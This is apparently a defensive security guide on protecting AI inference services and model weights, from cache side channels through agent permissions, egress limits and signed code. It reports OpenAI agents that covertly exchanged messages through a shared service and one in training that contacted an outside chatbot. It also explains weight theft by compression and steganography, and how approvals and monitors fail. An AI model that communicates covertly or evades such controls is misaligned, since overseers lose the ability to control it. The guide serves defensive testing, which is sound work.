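The harm was also uncertain, because Gu and colleagues could check whether someone had sent a particular text but couldn't reconstruct an unknown prompt. One wrong token ruins every later guess, and each guess enters the cache, so the attacker can't easily repeat a measurement. Gu and colleagues thought it might be easier to fill in a known template, such as a form with a space for a name. The attack in *Governing the KV Cache* has since recovered full prompts from a shared cache, so testers shouldn't dismiss this kind of leak as theoretical.

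### How a gateway can undo the separation

Most providers now keep a separate cache for each customer account or organisation. This separates customers only if each account belongs to one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the audit in November and December 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many providers under OpenRouter's own accounts.

Fahey found no sign that OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks shared cached prompts between two accounts that contacted them directly. When requests went through OpenRouter, every Groq response that reported a cached-token count showed a match with the other customer's prompt, and response times at Fireworks differed clearly. The sharing disappeared when customers had OpenRouter use their own provider accounts.

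The evidence for OpenAI was weaker. Only 4.8 per cent of the responses showed a match, well short of the 50 per cent threshold Fahey had set for detection. But random prompts shouldn't match another customer's at all, so even a few matches suggest some sharing. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey got no response after sending an invitation.

Many companies could make the same mistake. The 80-person company in the earlier example sends some customers' requests to Bedrock from one AWS account. If the model behind that account caches prompts by organisation, those customers may all share one cache. The company should use separate accounts, turn caching off, or ask the provider to separate the cache by end customer. On its own inference servers, it can include each customer's secret value in the fingerprints of that customer's cached blocks, so that blocks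 from different customers never match.

Separate caches for each customer usually slow responses only slightly, because customers rarely send the same long text. The exception is a company whose customers all use the same long instructions. It could cache those instructions once for everyone if they contain nothing private.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a customer's answers without having an account. Services often send an answer one token at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each packet. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Weiss and colleagues, who inferred the length of each token from packet sizes and partly reconstructed the answers.

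Attacks by Carlini and Nasr, and by Wei and colleagues, use the delays between packets. Many services speed up their answers by using a quick method to predict several tokens, which the main model then checks. Predictable text arrives in faster bursts, so the timing reveals some information about the content.

A company can pad packets to a fixed size and send tokens in regular groups, although the answer will appear a little less smoothly. Testers can record their own account's traffic and check whether packet sizes still follow token lengths. The test takes about an hour and can't expose anyone else's data.

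### Choosing a stronger barrier

A company can combine containers, virtual machines, dedicated hosts and partitioned accelerators. For example, it could give a customer a virtual machine with one partition of a GPU and run containers inside that virtual machine.

| Method | Protection | Cost | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Weakest, since one flaw in the kernel or GPU toolkit can expose the host | Lowest; many customers fit on one machine | Versions and settings are easy to check, but an unknown escape is hard to rule out |
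| Virtual machines | Stronger, since each has its own kernel; shared accelerators may still leak | Some extra memory and administration | Harder on rented machines, where the layer underneath belongs to the provider |
| Partitioned accelerators | Each customer gets a fixed part of the GPU; the rest of the machine needs its own barrier | Unused parts sit idle | Easy to test for leftover data, but hard to inspect the hardware |
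| Dedicated hosts | Strongest against leaks through hardware; networks, storage and administration tools may still be shared | Highest | Easy to confirm who uses the machine; shared services still need tests |

Ten customers who each need a tenth of a GPU can share one card, but giving each their own would take ten cards. Few companies will pay for that for every customer. They can reserve the stronger barriers for customers who run their own code, because most attacks on kernels and accelerators require the attacker to run code.

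Wiz advises companies to assume containers will fail and to add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. gVisor, a Google tool that puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel, is another option, but the first NVIDIA toolkit flaw affected it too. The 80-person company's customers send only prompts and documents, so they can reasonably share inference servers if their caches and documents are kept separate. If the company lets customers upload models, each model should run in its own virtual machine with a GPU no other customer is using.

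### A safe test with two accounts

Testers can check all of these boundaries with two fake customers, A and B, in different organisations. They put long random strings in A's prompts, documents and files, then use B to try to find them. Wiz did something similar at SAP, where it stored secrets in its own account and proved its access by retrieving them.

| Boundary | What the testers try | What should happen |
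|---|---|---|
| Host | Look for a marker file on a detached server from inside B's container | B can't see the file |
| Accelerator | Fill GPU memory with a marker value from A, then read the memory from B | B finds only zeros or its own data |
| Cache | Send the start of A's random prompt from B and compare the times | No difference from new prompts |
| Network | List the services that B's container can reach, and look for A's marked traffic | Only necessary services; none of A's traffic |
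| Storage | Request A's document from B, using its exact name | The service refuses |
| Image store | Try to replace a harmless image that belongs to A | The service refuses |

Memory tests should run on a detached server, because a program that reads leftover memory on the live service could capture a real customer's prompt. The program should search for the marker and discard everything else.

A negative result means little unless the test could have found a leak. To check the cache timing test, the testers first send the same text twice from A. If the second reply isn't faster, the test can't show whether B shares A's cache, and they should use the server's count of cached tokens instead.

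Both accounts also have to reach the same machine. Suppose the service spreads requests at random over 20 servers, each with its own cache. If A sends a prompt once, B has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a server that holds it. If A sends it 25 times, the chance rises to about 72 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁵). Testers who work for the company can avoid this by directing both accounts to one server.

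## Restricting what people, programs and AI agents can reach

Separating customers from one another doesn't stop an engineer, a deployment script or an AI agent that already has permission to enter the production environment. Permissions tend to accumulate because people gain them when they change teams or help with an outage and rarely give them up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, lists weak access controls among the security problems that have persisted for decades.

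The main remedy is to replace standing access, which a person or program holds all the time, with just-in-time access, which someone requests for a task and then expires. If 12 engineers can read a model's weights at any hour, a thief who steals their accounts has 2,016 person-hours of access a week (12 × 168). If the engineers together make ten two-hour requests a week, that falls to 20 person-hours, and security staff can treat any read outside those hours as suspicious.

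### One engineer's request

Suppose an engineer at the 80-person company needs to log in to an inference server that keeps running out of memory. On her company laptop, she logs in by touching a hardware security key, enters the repair ticket number and asks for one hour of access to that server. A colleague reads and approves the request. She then receives a credential that works only on that server and only for an hour, and a relay machine records what she does there.

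| Step | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Managed device | The login service checks the laptop's certificate and updates | Malicious software arrives after the check |
| Hardware security key | The login service sends a challenge that the key answers only for the genuine site | A thief copies the browser's logged-in session and doesn't need the key |
| Stated reason | The approval tool requires an open ticket | The ticket is real but has nothing to do with the request |
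| Second person's approval | The permission system withholds access until someone else approves | An administrator grants access directly in the cloud account |
| Short-lived credential | The credential issuer sets the server, the permitted actions and the end time | The role is too broad and also opens the weight storage |
| Recorded session | The relay machine is the only route to the server | A forgotten network rule allows a direct connection |
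| Automatic expiry | The server rejects expired credentials | The server checks only new connections, so an open session continues |

The engineer could also get around the expiry by using her hour to create a second account on the server that would still work the next day. Her role therefore shouldn't allow her to create credentials, and the company can rebuild the server from its approved template after she finishes. The recordings need protection too, since they may contain customers' prompts.

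The company also has to decide what happens when one of these components stops working. If the relay breaks, refusing new sessions is usually right, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the recording by crashing the relay. But if the login service refuses everyone, it may also lock out the engineers who could repair it, which is the main reason to have an emergency account.

### What RAND recommends and companies have published

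In May 2025, Anthropic described a similar procedure for its model weights. Any employee who needs them must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic described two-party authorisation as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations, and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

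Two-party control is one of the few safeguards that would hinder the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 left out of scope, because they would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Anthropic may therefore have had more protection against these insiders than it promised. The published rule covers employees, so a tester would still need to find out how programs get access.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives less detail. It lists multi-party approval, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging among the protections for "unreleased" weights, which presumably include those of models that customers can use but not download. Only authorised staff may use interfaces to the weights, and OpenAI regularly reviews and rate-limits their access. But the framework doesn't specify how many people must approve a request or how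 long access lasts, so an outsider couldn't use it to judge whether a particular grant of access broke the rules.

RAND is more specific. Its SL3 rules add to those for SL2:

| | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Up to 100 with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy the weights |
| Duration | The security team frequently removes unnecessary permissions | Nobody has persistent access |
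| Login | A hardware key for each sensitive action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds | The same |
| Approval | No second approver | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, for a full copy of the weights |
| Copies | Several may exist if all follow the rules | A few central locations |
| Review | Records that nobody can edit | Also a security review before sensitive actions, which may cause a significant delay |

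Anthropic's rule resembles RAND's SL3 in its approvals and time limits, but SL3 also restricts what staff can do once approved. They must use an interface that makes copying difficult, or work on an isolated network. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns a single weight could let an engineer copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if that number fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict, since someone studying a model's answers doesn't need a copy of its weights. But RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) requires full access. A strict cap could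 therefore slow some safety research as well as product work.

### Programs that can't wait for approval

An inference server that crashes at 3 a.m. has to reload the model weights before it can serve customers again. If a person had to approve every restart, the service would stay down until an approver was available. In a large cluster, approvers would probably also start accepting requests without reading them. Programs therefore often have standing access to the weights through service accounts, so checks that require a person to touch a security key or explain a request don't work for them.

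The company can require approval earlier, when someone changes the program. Two people review its code and settings, and the program then runs within the limits they approved, without further approval. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this review for security-related code, whether by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, for sensitive code, it required extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on all of them, and a designated team for each critical part.

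Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, and a model may notice an error that a tired engineer would miss. But if one copy of a model writes a change and another approves it, both may make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction. RAND's rule requires two *people*. A sensible compromise is to let a model reject a change or send it for closer review, but not give the second approval for code that can reach the weights.

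Each program should also have a narrow role. An inference server needs to read the files of the model it serves, but not to change them or list other models. The deployment pipeline can tell the server which approved version to load without having access to the weights. A backup program can add new copies without being able to delete old ones or restore them to an arbitrary folder. If all three programs share one account, an intruder who takes over any of them can steal the weights, replace them and destroy the backups.

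Workload identity removes the need to store a permanent password for each program. The platform that runs the program issues a signed statement of what the program is and where it runs. A credential service checks the signature and returns a credential that may last 15 minutes, so an attacker who finds it in an old log can't use it.

Workload identity confirms only which program is making a request. An attacker who controls the inference server can request a new credential every 15 minutes, just as the server does. An engineer allowed to start any program under the server's identity may also gain access to everything that identity can reach. Testers should therefore check who can start or change a program as well as what the program itself can read.

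### Separate permissions for each agent

An AI agent is harder to restrict than an ordinary service account because nobody knows in advance which actions it will take. A backup program does much the same thing every night, while a coding agent might read a file, change a network rule or follow an instruction hidden in an error message. Its developers also want to give it wide access so that it doesn't get stuck.

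OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for models in research and models that OpenAI staff use at work. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the models used by staff can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and at that stage it relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, automatic safeguards and monitoring.

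OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that checks the agent's actions and sends potentially dangerous ones back to the user. This could prevent many accidents, but it isn't two-party approval. The user who decides also gave the agent the task, so an engineer who wanted to steal something could approve the action. For access to the weights, someone else should decide.

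Agents often borrow the permissions of whoever started them. This is convenient, but an engineer who can read customers' documents may only want the agent to fix a spelling mistake on a web page. It is safer to give the agent its own identity and allow an action only if all of these permit it:

permitted actions = agent's role ∩ user's permissions ∩ needs of the task

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". Including the user's permissions prevents a junior employee from using a powerful agent to open files that the employee can't open. Including the task's needs prevents an agent working for a senior engineer from accessing the weight storage when the task doesn't require it.

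Every agent should have its own credentials, even if 100 agents run the same model. If they share an account, the log can't show which agent deleted a file, and revoking the account stops all 100. An agent that starts a sub-agent should be able to pass on only some of its permissions, and these should expire no later than its own.

Separate credentials don't isolate agents that can write to the same place. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to a shared software package service. An assessor who looked at each agent alone could easily have judged its access to that service harmless. OpenAI later removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges in its research environment.

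When an agent needs approval, the approver should see the exact command and the files or machines it affects, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. The system should then run only that command. If the agent can edit the command after approval, it could get permission to read a log and then delete the log instead.

### Twelve names and forty people

The official access list may omit many people who could obtain a model's weights. In this invented example, the company's list names 12 people who can read its private weights. The testers want to know how many people could obtain them by any route without anyone else's agreement.

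They start from the weight storage and work backwards. First they list every person, group and program that can read the files. Then they add anyone who can control something on that list, such as by joining a group, resetting an account's password or changing a program's code. They repeat this until they find nobody new. In symbols, they start with the set R₀, which contains only the weights, and calculate

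Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {*x* : *x* can read or control something in Rₙ}

until the set stops growing. The symbol ∪ means that they combine the two sets. A step that really requires two people doesn't count as a route for either of them alone.

| Route (invented figures) | People with this route | Already counted | Newly found | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official access list | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Membership of an old engineering group | 17 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
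| Right to change the deployment pipeline without review | 19 | 8 | 11 | 34 |
| Right to restore backups to any folder | 9 | 3 | 6 | 40 |

Half the company can therefore copy the weights, twice as many people as RAND would allow at SL3. The extra 28 people may have done nothing wrong, and some may not know they have this access. A pipeline engineer who has never opened the weight folder can still change a script so that its service account copies the files elsewhere.

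Closing one route may remove access from fewer people than the table suggests. Suppose the company removes the old group's permission, which added 11 people. If five of them can also change the pipeline, the total falls by only six, to 34. Requiring a second person to review every pipeline change then removes access from 16 people, those five and the 11 in the pipeline row, which leaves 18. Requiring approval for restored backups leaves the original 12. The company can then replace their standing access with the right to request it.

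The total also depends on the company's agents. If a coding agent can change the pipeline without review and takes instructions from anyone in the company's chat system, all 80 employees may have a route to the weights, and so may a customer whose support message the agent reads.

The calculation can include routes that a firewall blocks, and it can also miss routes that work. For example, a tool that examines only the cloud account may miss permissions in the source-code service or with an outside backup supplier. The testers should therefore try to access the marker file beside the weights using at least one account from each route.

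Afterwards, the company should rerun the calculation every day and alert someone when the total rises. An engineer who adds a new employee to an old group probably won't realise that this gives the newcomer access to the weights.

### Testing credentials and approvals

Testers should check that an expired credential can't open a new connection. They should also open a session a few minutes before another credential expires and check whether they can still run commands afterwards.

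Testers also revoke a valid credential before it expires, as the company would after a theft, and time how long each system keeps accepting it. Cached permission checks usually cause some delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to OpenAI, a stop order for its research workloads can take up to 35 seconds to halt a model's output because of such a cache, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An agent that issues one command a second could run up to 35 more commands in that time. If OpenAI's central control system fails, output also stops, so an agent couldn't keep working by disabling that system.

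When an AI agent has to be stopped, people usually take longer to act than the software does. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and someone began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A test that measures only how fast the off switch works would miss most of that delay. Testers should also measure how long someone with authority takes to decide to use it.

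Testers can check whether approvers read what they are approving by submitting requests that nobody should grant. One might cite a closed ticket, and another might ask for the model weights to investigate a billing error. Sampling old approvals is not enough for this, because it shows only whether someone clicked "approve". The rules of engagement need to permit the false requests, since they involve deceiving staff, and an approval should open only a dummy folder.

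An attacker who can keep asking may get a false request approved even if each approver rarely makes a mistake. If six approvers would each independently accept a false request 10 per cent of the time, an attacker who asks all six has about a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁶). The approval tool should show earlier refusals to every approver and prevent a requester who has been refused from trying the next person.

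Agents need the same tests. The testers give an agent a task that requires a forbidden file and see whether it can get the file through another account, a shared folder or a second agent. They also disable the account of the employee who started the agent. If the agent keeps working with that employee's permissions, a dismissed employee could leave behind an agent that still has access.

Outsiders may do some of this work in future. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers host independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. The assessors would continuously examine internal agents' permissions and security controls, among other things, and report at least quarterly. Their accounts would also be worth stealing, so they should be subject to the same approval and expiry rules as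 everyone else's.

### The emergency account

Many companies keep an emergency, or "break-glass", account that doesn't depend on the login service or approval tool, so engineers can still get in if either fails during an outage. This account can easily become the weakest point in the environment because it bypasses most of the checks on an engineer's request.

The company can preserve two-party approval by keeping the account's password in one safe and its security key in another, with different people able to open each. Any use of the account should immediately alert several people who don't hold it, through a channel that works when the main systems are down. Afterwards, someone replaces the password and checks what the user did.

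The account also doesn't need access to everything. Restarting servers and returning to an earlier approved version will end many outages, and neither requires reading the weights or customers' documents.

To test the emergency account, a tester logs in at 3 a.m. on an agreed date that only a senior manager and a deputy know about, opens a harmless page and waits. If the on-call engineer phones about it within ten minutes, the alert works. If nobody raises the login until a meeting the following week, an intruder would have had several days of access. The company should also try the account in a separate test environment with the login service switched off, since people sometimes discover during a real outage that the emergency account depends on the system that has failed.

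At the highest levels of protection, RAND would give up some of this flexibility. SL5 rules out alternative ways to recover encryption keys and puts security ahead of availability, even when engineers are fixing a critical production problem. A company that serves customers around the clock would find these requirements very hard to accept. They make more sense for an isolated store of weights than for the servers that answer requests.

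### Delay, outages and exceptions

Approval takes time even when everything works. If the company's engineers make 60 requests a week, and each takes ten minutes of waiting and three minutes of a colleague's time, approvals take up 13 working hours a week. A company of 80 people can tolerate that. The effect of the delay is much less predictable during an outage, when ten minutes of waiting may mean ten more minutes without service for every customer.

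Approving an on-call role in advance avoids most of this delay. Two managers approve the week's rota, and the engineer on duty can then restart servers or return to an approved version without asking anyone. Reading weights or customers' data still requires a second person, so the company may need to pay someone else to be on call or find approvers in another time zone.

Making the changes can disrupt work more than the daily delays do. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. A significant number of workloads were still on hold in August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new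 environment first. Its extra monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Few companies can stop that much work at once, so they make exceptions. An old program may not support short-lived credentials, or a supplier may need access before its staff have security keys. Anthropic's 2025 plans included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls and tracking whether staff resolved them on time, which suggests it had enough exceptions to need managing.

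Each exception should have an owner, a reason, an extra safeguard and an end date. The permission system should enforce the end date, because a reminder email is easy to ignore. If an old program still needs its permanent password by then, its owner has to ask two people to renew the exception, and they can ask why nobody has replaced the program.

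## Limiting what can leave and what code can run

An engineer with approved access to a model's weights could still copy them during the approved hour, and so could an intruder who takes over the engineer's session. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights and which programs run there. Limits on outgoing data help protect large models because their weights can take up a terabyte (TB) or more, whereas a stolen password fits in a short message.

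### Three ways to work with the weights

At SL3, RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They would work through one of three kinds of interface, unless the security team approved another:

| Interface | Work it permits | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions only | Answering customers; some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Running new code on the weights | A function may reveal more than its reviewers realised |
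| Any code, with capped output | Experiments with small results, such as statistics | Copying the weights quickly | A patient thief, or a cap that is too high |
| Isolated network | Debugging and interpretability research with full access | Sending anything to the outside world | Expensive, and somebody may smuggle in a storage device |

For customers, a reviewed function accepts text and returns tokens. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggests two more functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the results of the final layer. The other takes corrections to those results and computes the matching corrections to the input. RAND warns against functions that return single weights. It also warns against letting engineers use any loss function they choose (the formula that scores the model's output) and see the score, because an engineer could write a formula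 whose score depends on a few chosen weights, then do the same for the rest.

With capped output, researchers can upload any code through one connection and receive the results through a second, slower one. This works for a page of statistics, but not for gigabytes of the model's internal calculations.

On an isolated network, engineers can run any code and see all its output. The machines have no outside connections or working USB ports, and guards stop people from carrying electronic devices in or out. The method assumes that nobody can take much away in their memory or on paper. RAND expects it to become harder to tell whether someone is carrying a device.

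A frontier developer will probably need all three. Testers can check a reviewed function by running it on a small dummy model and trying to reconstruct the weights from the function's output. They can check the isolated network by trying to carry a harmless storage device past the guards.

### How long a theft would take

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed in data centres, and about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

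In RAND's example of capped output, each researcher can output 1 gigabyte (GB) a month, and there are up to 50 accounts. Thieves who controlled every account and used its full quota would need 20 months to copy out a 1-terabyte model. They may need less data than that, because models often still work well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which reduces the file to 250 GB. A thief might also settle for part of a model. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size.

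Even that may not be cautious enough. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that thieves could shrink models by a factor of 16 to 100. They point out that a thief can spend weeks repairing a damaged copy, whereas ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run.

| What the thief takes from a 1 TB model | Size | Time at 50 GB a month |
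|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 1,000 GB | 20 months |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 5 months |
| A tenth of the stored size | 100 GB | 2 months |
| A copy compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 5 to 6 weeks |
| A copy compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 6 days |

The evidence for 16-fold compression comes mainly from one small model. Brown and colleagues reduced Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it with further training on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its developers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model with random weights, given the same further training, scored 25.6, about what guessing would achieve, so the compressed file kept most of the original model's knowledge.

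A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The case for 100-fold compression is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. Brown and colleagues didn't fully test whether that model still worked. A company could reasonably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as the worst case.

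RAND's figures need checking before anyone uses them to configure a network. RAND suggests that total output through this interface might stay below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. But 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each could take out 600 GB a year. To stay within 10 GB, each account could have only about 17 MB a month. If all 100 people whom RAND allows to use the interface had the full quota, all the times in the table would halve.

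RAND's other example, a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, does meet the 1 per cent limit, since it releases about 3.5 GB a year. RAND describes this speed as about 100 bits a second, but it is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, a second, so RAND may have confused bits with bytes.

At SL4, the cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected area. RAND gives the example of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which for a 1 TB model is about 12,700 bits per second, slower than a mid-1990s dial-up modem.

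### Why ordinary answers complicate the limit

A server that answers customers has to send data out all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day move in and out of their data centres. If a company needs to send out 500 GB of answers a day, a cap that allows this would also let 1 TB of weights leave in two days.

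The thief would still have to disguise the weights. An attacker who controls an inference server can hide small pieces of them in normal-looking answers (steganography) and send those answers to fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

days = (model size × compression) ÷ (daily output per account × accounts × hidden share)

They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each and an attacker with 200,000 accounts who can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. Compression reduces the model to 1/32 of its size. With those assumptions, the formula gives these times:

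| What each account receives in a day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Those and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of those and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the company has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of noticing the theft. The text-only theft would then succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time without compression (0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰) and 83 per cent of the time with it (0.999¹⁸⁸).

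The absolute times are rough, because few attackers could run 200,000 accounts and the estimate ignores the greater chance of detection when they send more data. The differences between the rows are more useful. Adding one image a day multiplies the output by about 50, so a company that launches an image feature could badly weaken its egress limit without changing its network settings.

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the ones that assemble and send images, speech and video. The link from the language model then only has to carry text, so the company can tightly cap its traffic.

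Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using a number called a seed. If the company records the seed, it can rerun the same prompt later and should get nearly the same answer. An attacker who changes words to hide data will cause extra mismatches between the two answers.

In this scheme, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server rechecks a random sample. The check is faster than generating the original answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. Some legitimate answers differ slightly when rechecked because processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The checker therefore estimates how likely each token was and flags those that rounding is unlikely to explain.

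On a model with 30 billion parameters, this limited the data an undetected attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. But a thief who first compressed the weights by a factor of 16 might finish in about 13 days, so the company would still need to watch for other signs of an intruder.

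The scheme also depends on the attacker being unable to control the checking server, alter the logs, predict which answers the server will check, or send data by another route. Testers should try all four. They can also hide a harmless message in a test account's answers and see whether the server flags it.

Changing the weights to make them harder to steal has worked less well. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder. They also added a hidden mark to one layer of a model, which took about a tenth of a second. The mark records when and where that copy was in use, which could help after a theft. It survived further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

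### Setting and testing an egress limit

In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary and experimental. Because of them, the company had already had to work out how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected to tighten the limits over time until thieves would find it very difficult to copy the model weights before someone noticed. Anthropic didn't publish the data rates it allowed, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would have taken.

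RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would disrupt little work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both views may be right for different systems. A very low cap can work for a research server that returns a few charts a day, but not for a public video service.

A company can use the program that returns results, a network device or hardware to limit how fast data leaves. An intruder who takes over the program can probably remove a limit set in it. A separate network device is safer, provided the same administrator account doesn't control both the device and the program. At SL4, RAND calls for a physical limit, such as a cable that can't carry data above the permitted rate, and simple hardware at the boundary that can't run arbitrary code.

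To test the limit, testers put a large marked dummy file beside the weights and try to send it to a machine they control by every route that data may legitimately take, including customers' answers, logs, backups, monitoring tools and administrators' sessions. For each route, they record the speed, the time until an alert and the time until somebody or something stops the transfer. The likely loss is

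data lost = speed × time until the transfer stops

| Speed | Stopped after 15 minutes | After 2.5 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 gigabits a second | 1,125 GB | 11,250 GB | 108,000 GB |
| 10 megabits a second | 1.1 GB | 11 GB | 108 GB |
| 12,700 bits a second | 0.001 GB | 0.014 GB | 0.14 GB |

At 10 megabits a second, a company that takes 24 hours to react would lose 108 GB. That is more than a tenth of a 1 TB model, which RAND suggests may be enough. Halving either the speed or the reaction time would halve the loss. A quick alert isn't enough on its own, since staff may take hours to act, as they did in OpenAI's September incident.

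Testers should also use all the routes at once, because ten routes limited to 10 megabits a second each can together carry 100. They should send an encrypted copy in case the alarm only detects the marker. They should send another copy slowly over several days, just below the speed that triggers an alert.

Afterwards, the company can leave a dummy file in place as a trap. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, and raising an alert if anyone opens it. Many experts doubt that such traps work, but this one costs little and should cause few false alarms.

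Egress limits do little to protect small secrets. The 80-person company in the earlier examples might store its private changes to an open model in a separate 200-megabyte file. At 10 megabits a second, that file would leave in under three minutes, and a customer's contract in under a second. This company should put more of its effort into controlling who can read the files.

### Running only signed code

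A thief also needs a program to read, compress and send the weights. A company can make it harder to run such a program by having its servers run only software it has signed. After engineers approve a change, the build service turns the source code into a program, calculates its fingerprint and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. Before starting the program, the server recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. The server can also refuse to run versions that the company has withdrawn or that lack the required approvals.

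Anthropic reported in 2025 that its build pipeline verified signatures using SLSA, a public framework for recording how software was built. It also allowed only approved programs to run on staff devices, which it said would help block less sophisticated malware.

RAND recommends SLSA's third level at SL4 but warns against relying on it too heavily. SLSA records can show which service built a program, but not whether the source code was malicious. The company also has to check the program's third-party packages separately. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many packages. Securing or replacing them would take a great deal of work.

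Signing a program also doesn't remove its flaws. The attacker at NEAR AI broke in through SGLang, which the company had presumably chosen to run. Signing would not stop such an attack, though it might stop the attacker from installing another program afterwards.

Testers can try to start each of these on a detached server, which should refuse all of them:

- a program with no signature
- a signed program with one byte changed
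- a correctly signed old version that the company has withdrawn
- a program signed with the key that engineers use for testing
- an unsigned script, run by a signed copy of Python

The unsigned script is the most likely to run, because many systems check Python itself but not the scripts it opens. The company can't simply remove Python, because much inference software is written in it, but it can sign the server's whole set of files and make them read-only. RAND also recommends keeping a protected reference copy of security software and frequently comparing the live copies with it.

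### Keeping the weights encrypted while a model runs

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system can then normally read them from memory. With confidential computing, the processor creates a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read. This protection could be extended from ordinary processors to GPUs only in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by the blogger elsiejang1. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production on GPUs.

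The protected area is useful only if the company can tell what is running there. Attestation provides the evidence, usually in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware records fingerprints of the software it loads into the protected area.
2. The chip signs those fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. A key service on another machine checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
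4. If they match, the service sends a key for decrypting the weights, in a form that only the protected area can read.

An intruder who alters the serving software would change its fingerprint, and the key service would not send the key. The service must also check that the machine has its security updates, because a machine without them may still produce a correctly signed statement. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists more than a dozen flaws, many with 2025 identifiers. Testers should therefore check that the service withholds the key from a machine with old firmware.

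RAND adds that to protect weights this way, the hardware must withstand physical attacks, which it said GPU versions did not in 2024. The encryption key must never leave the protected area, and that area must run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else. Official US guidance is still in progress. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a first public draft for NIST, covers confidential computing for cloud workloads.

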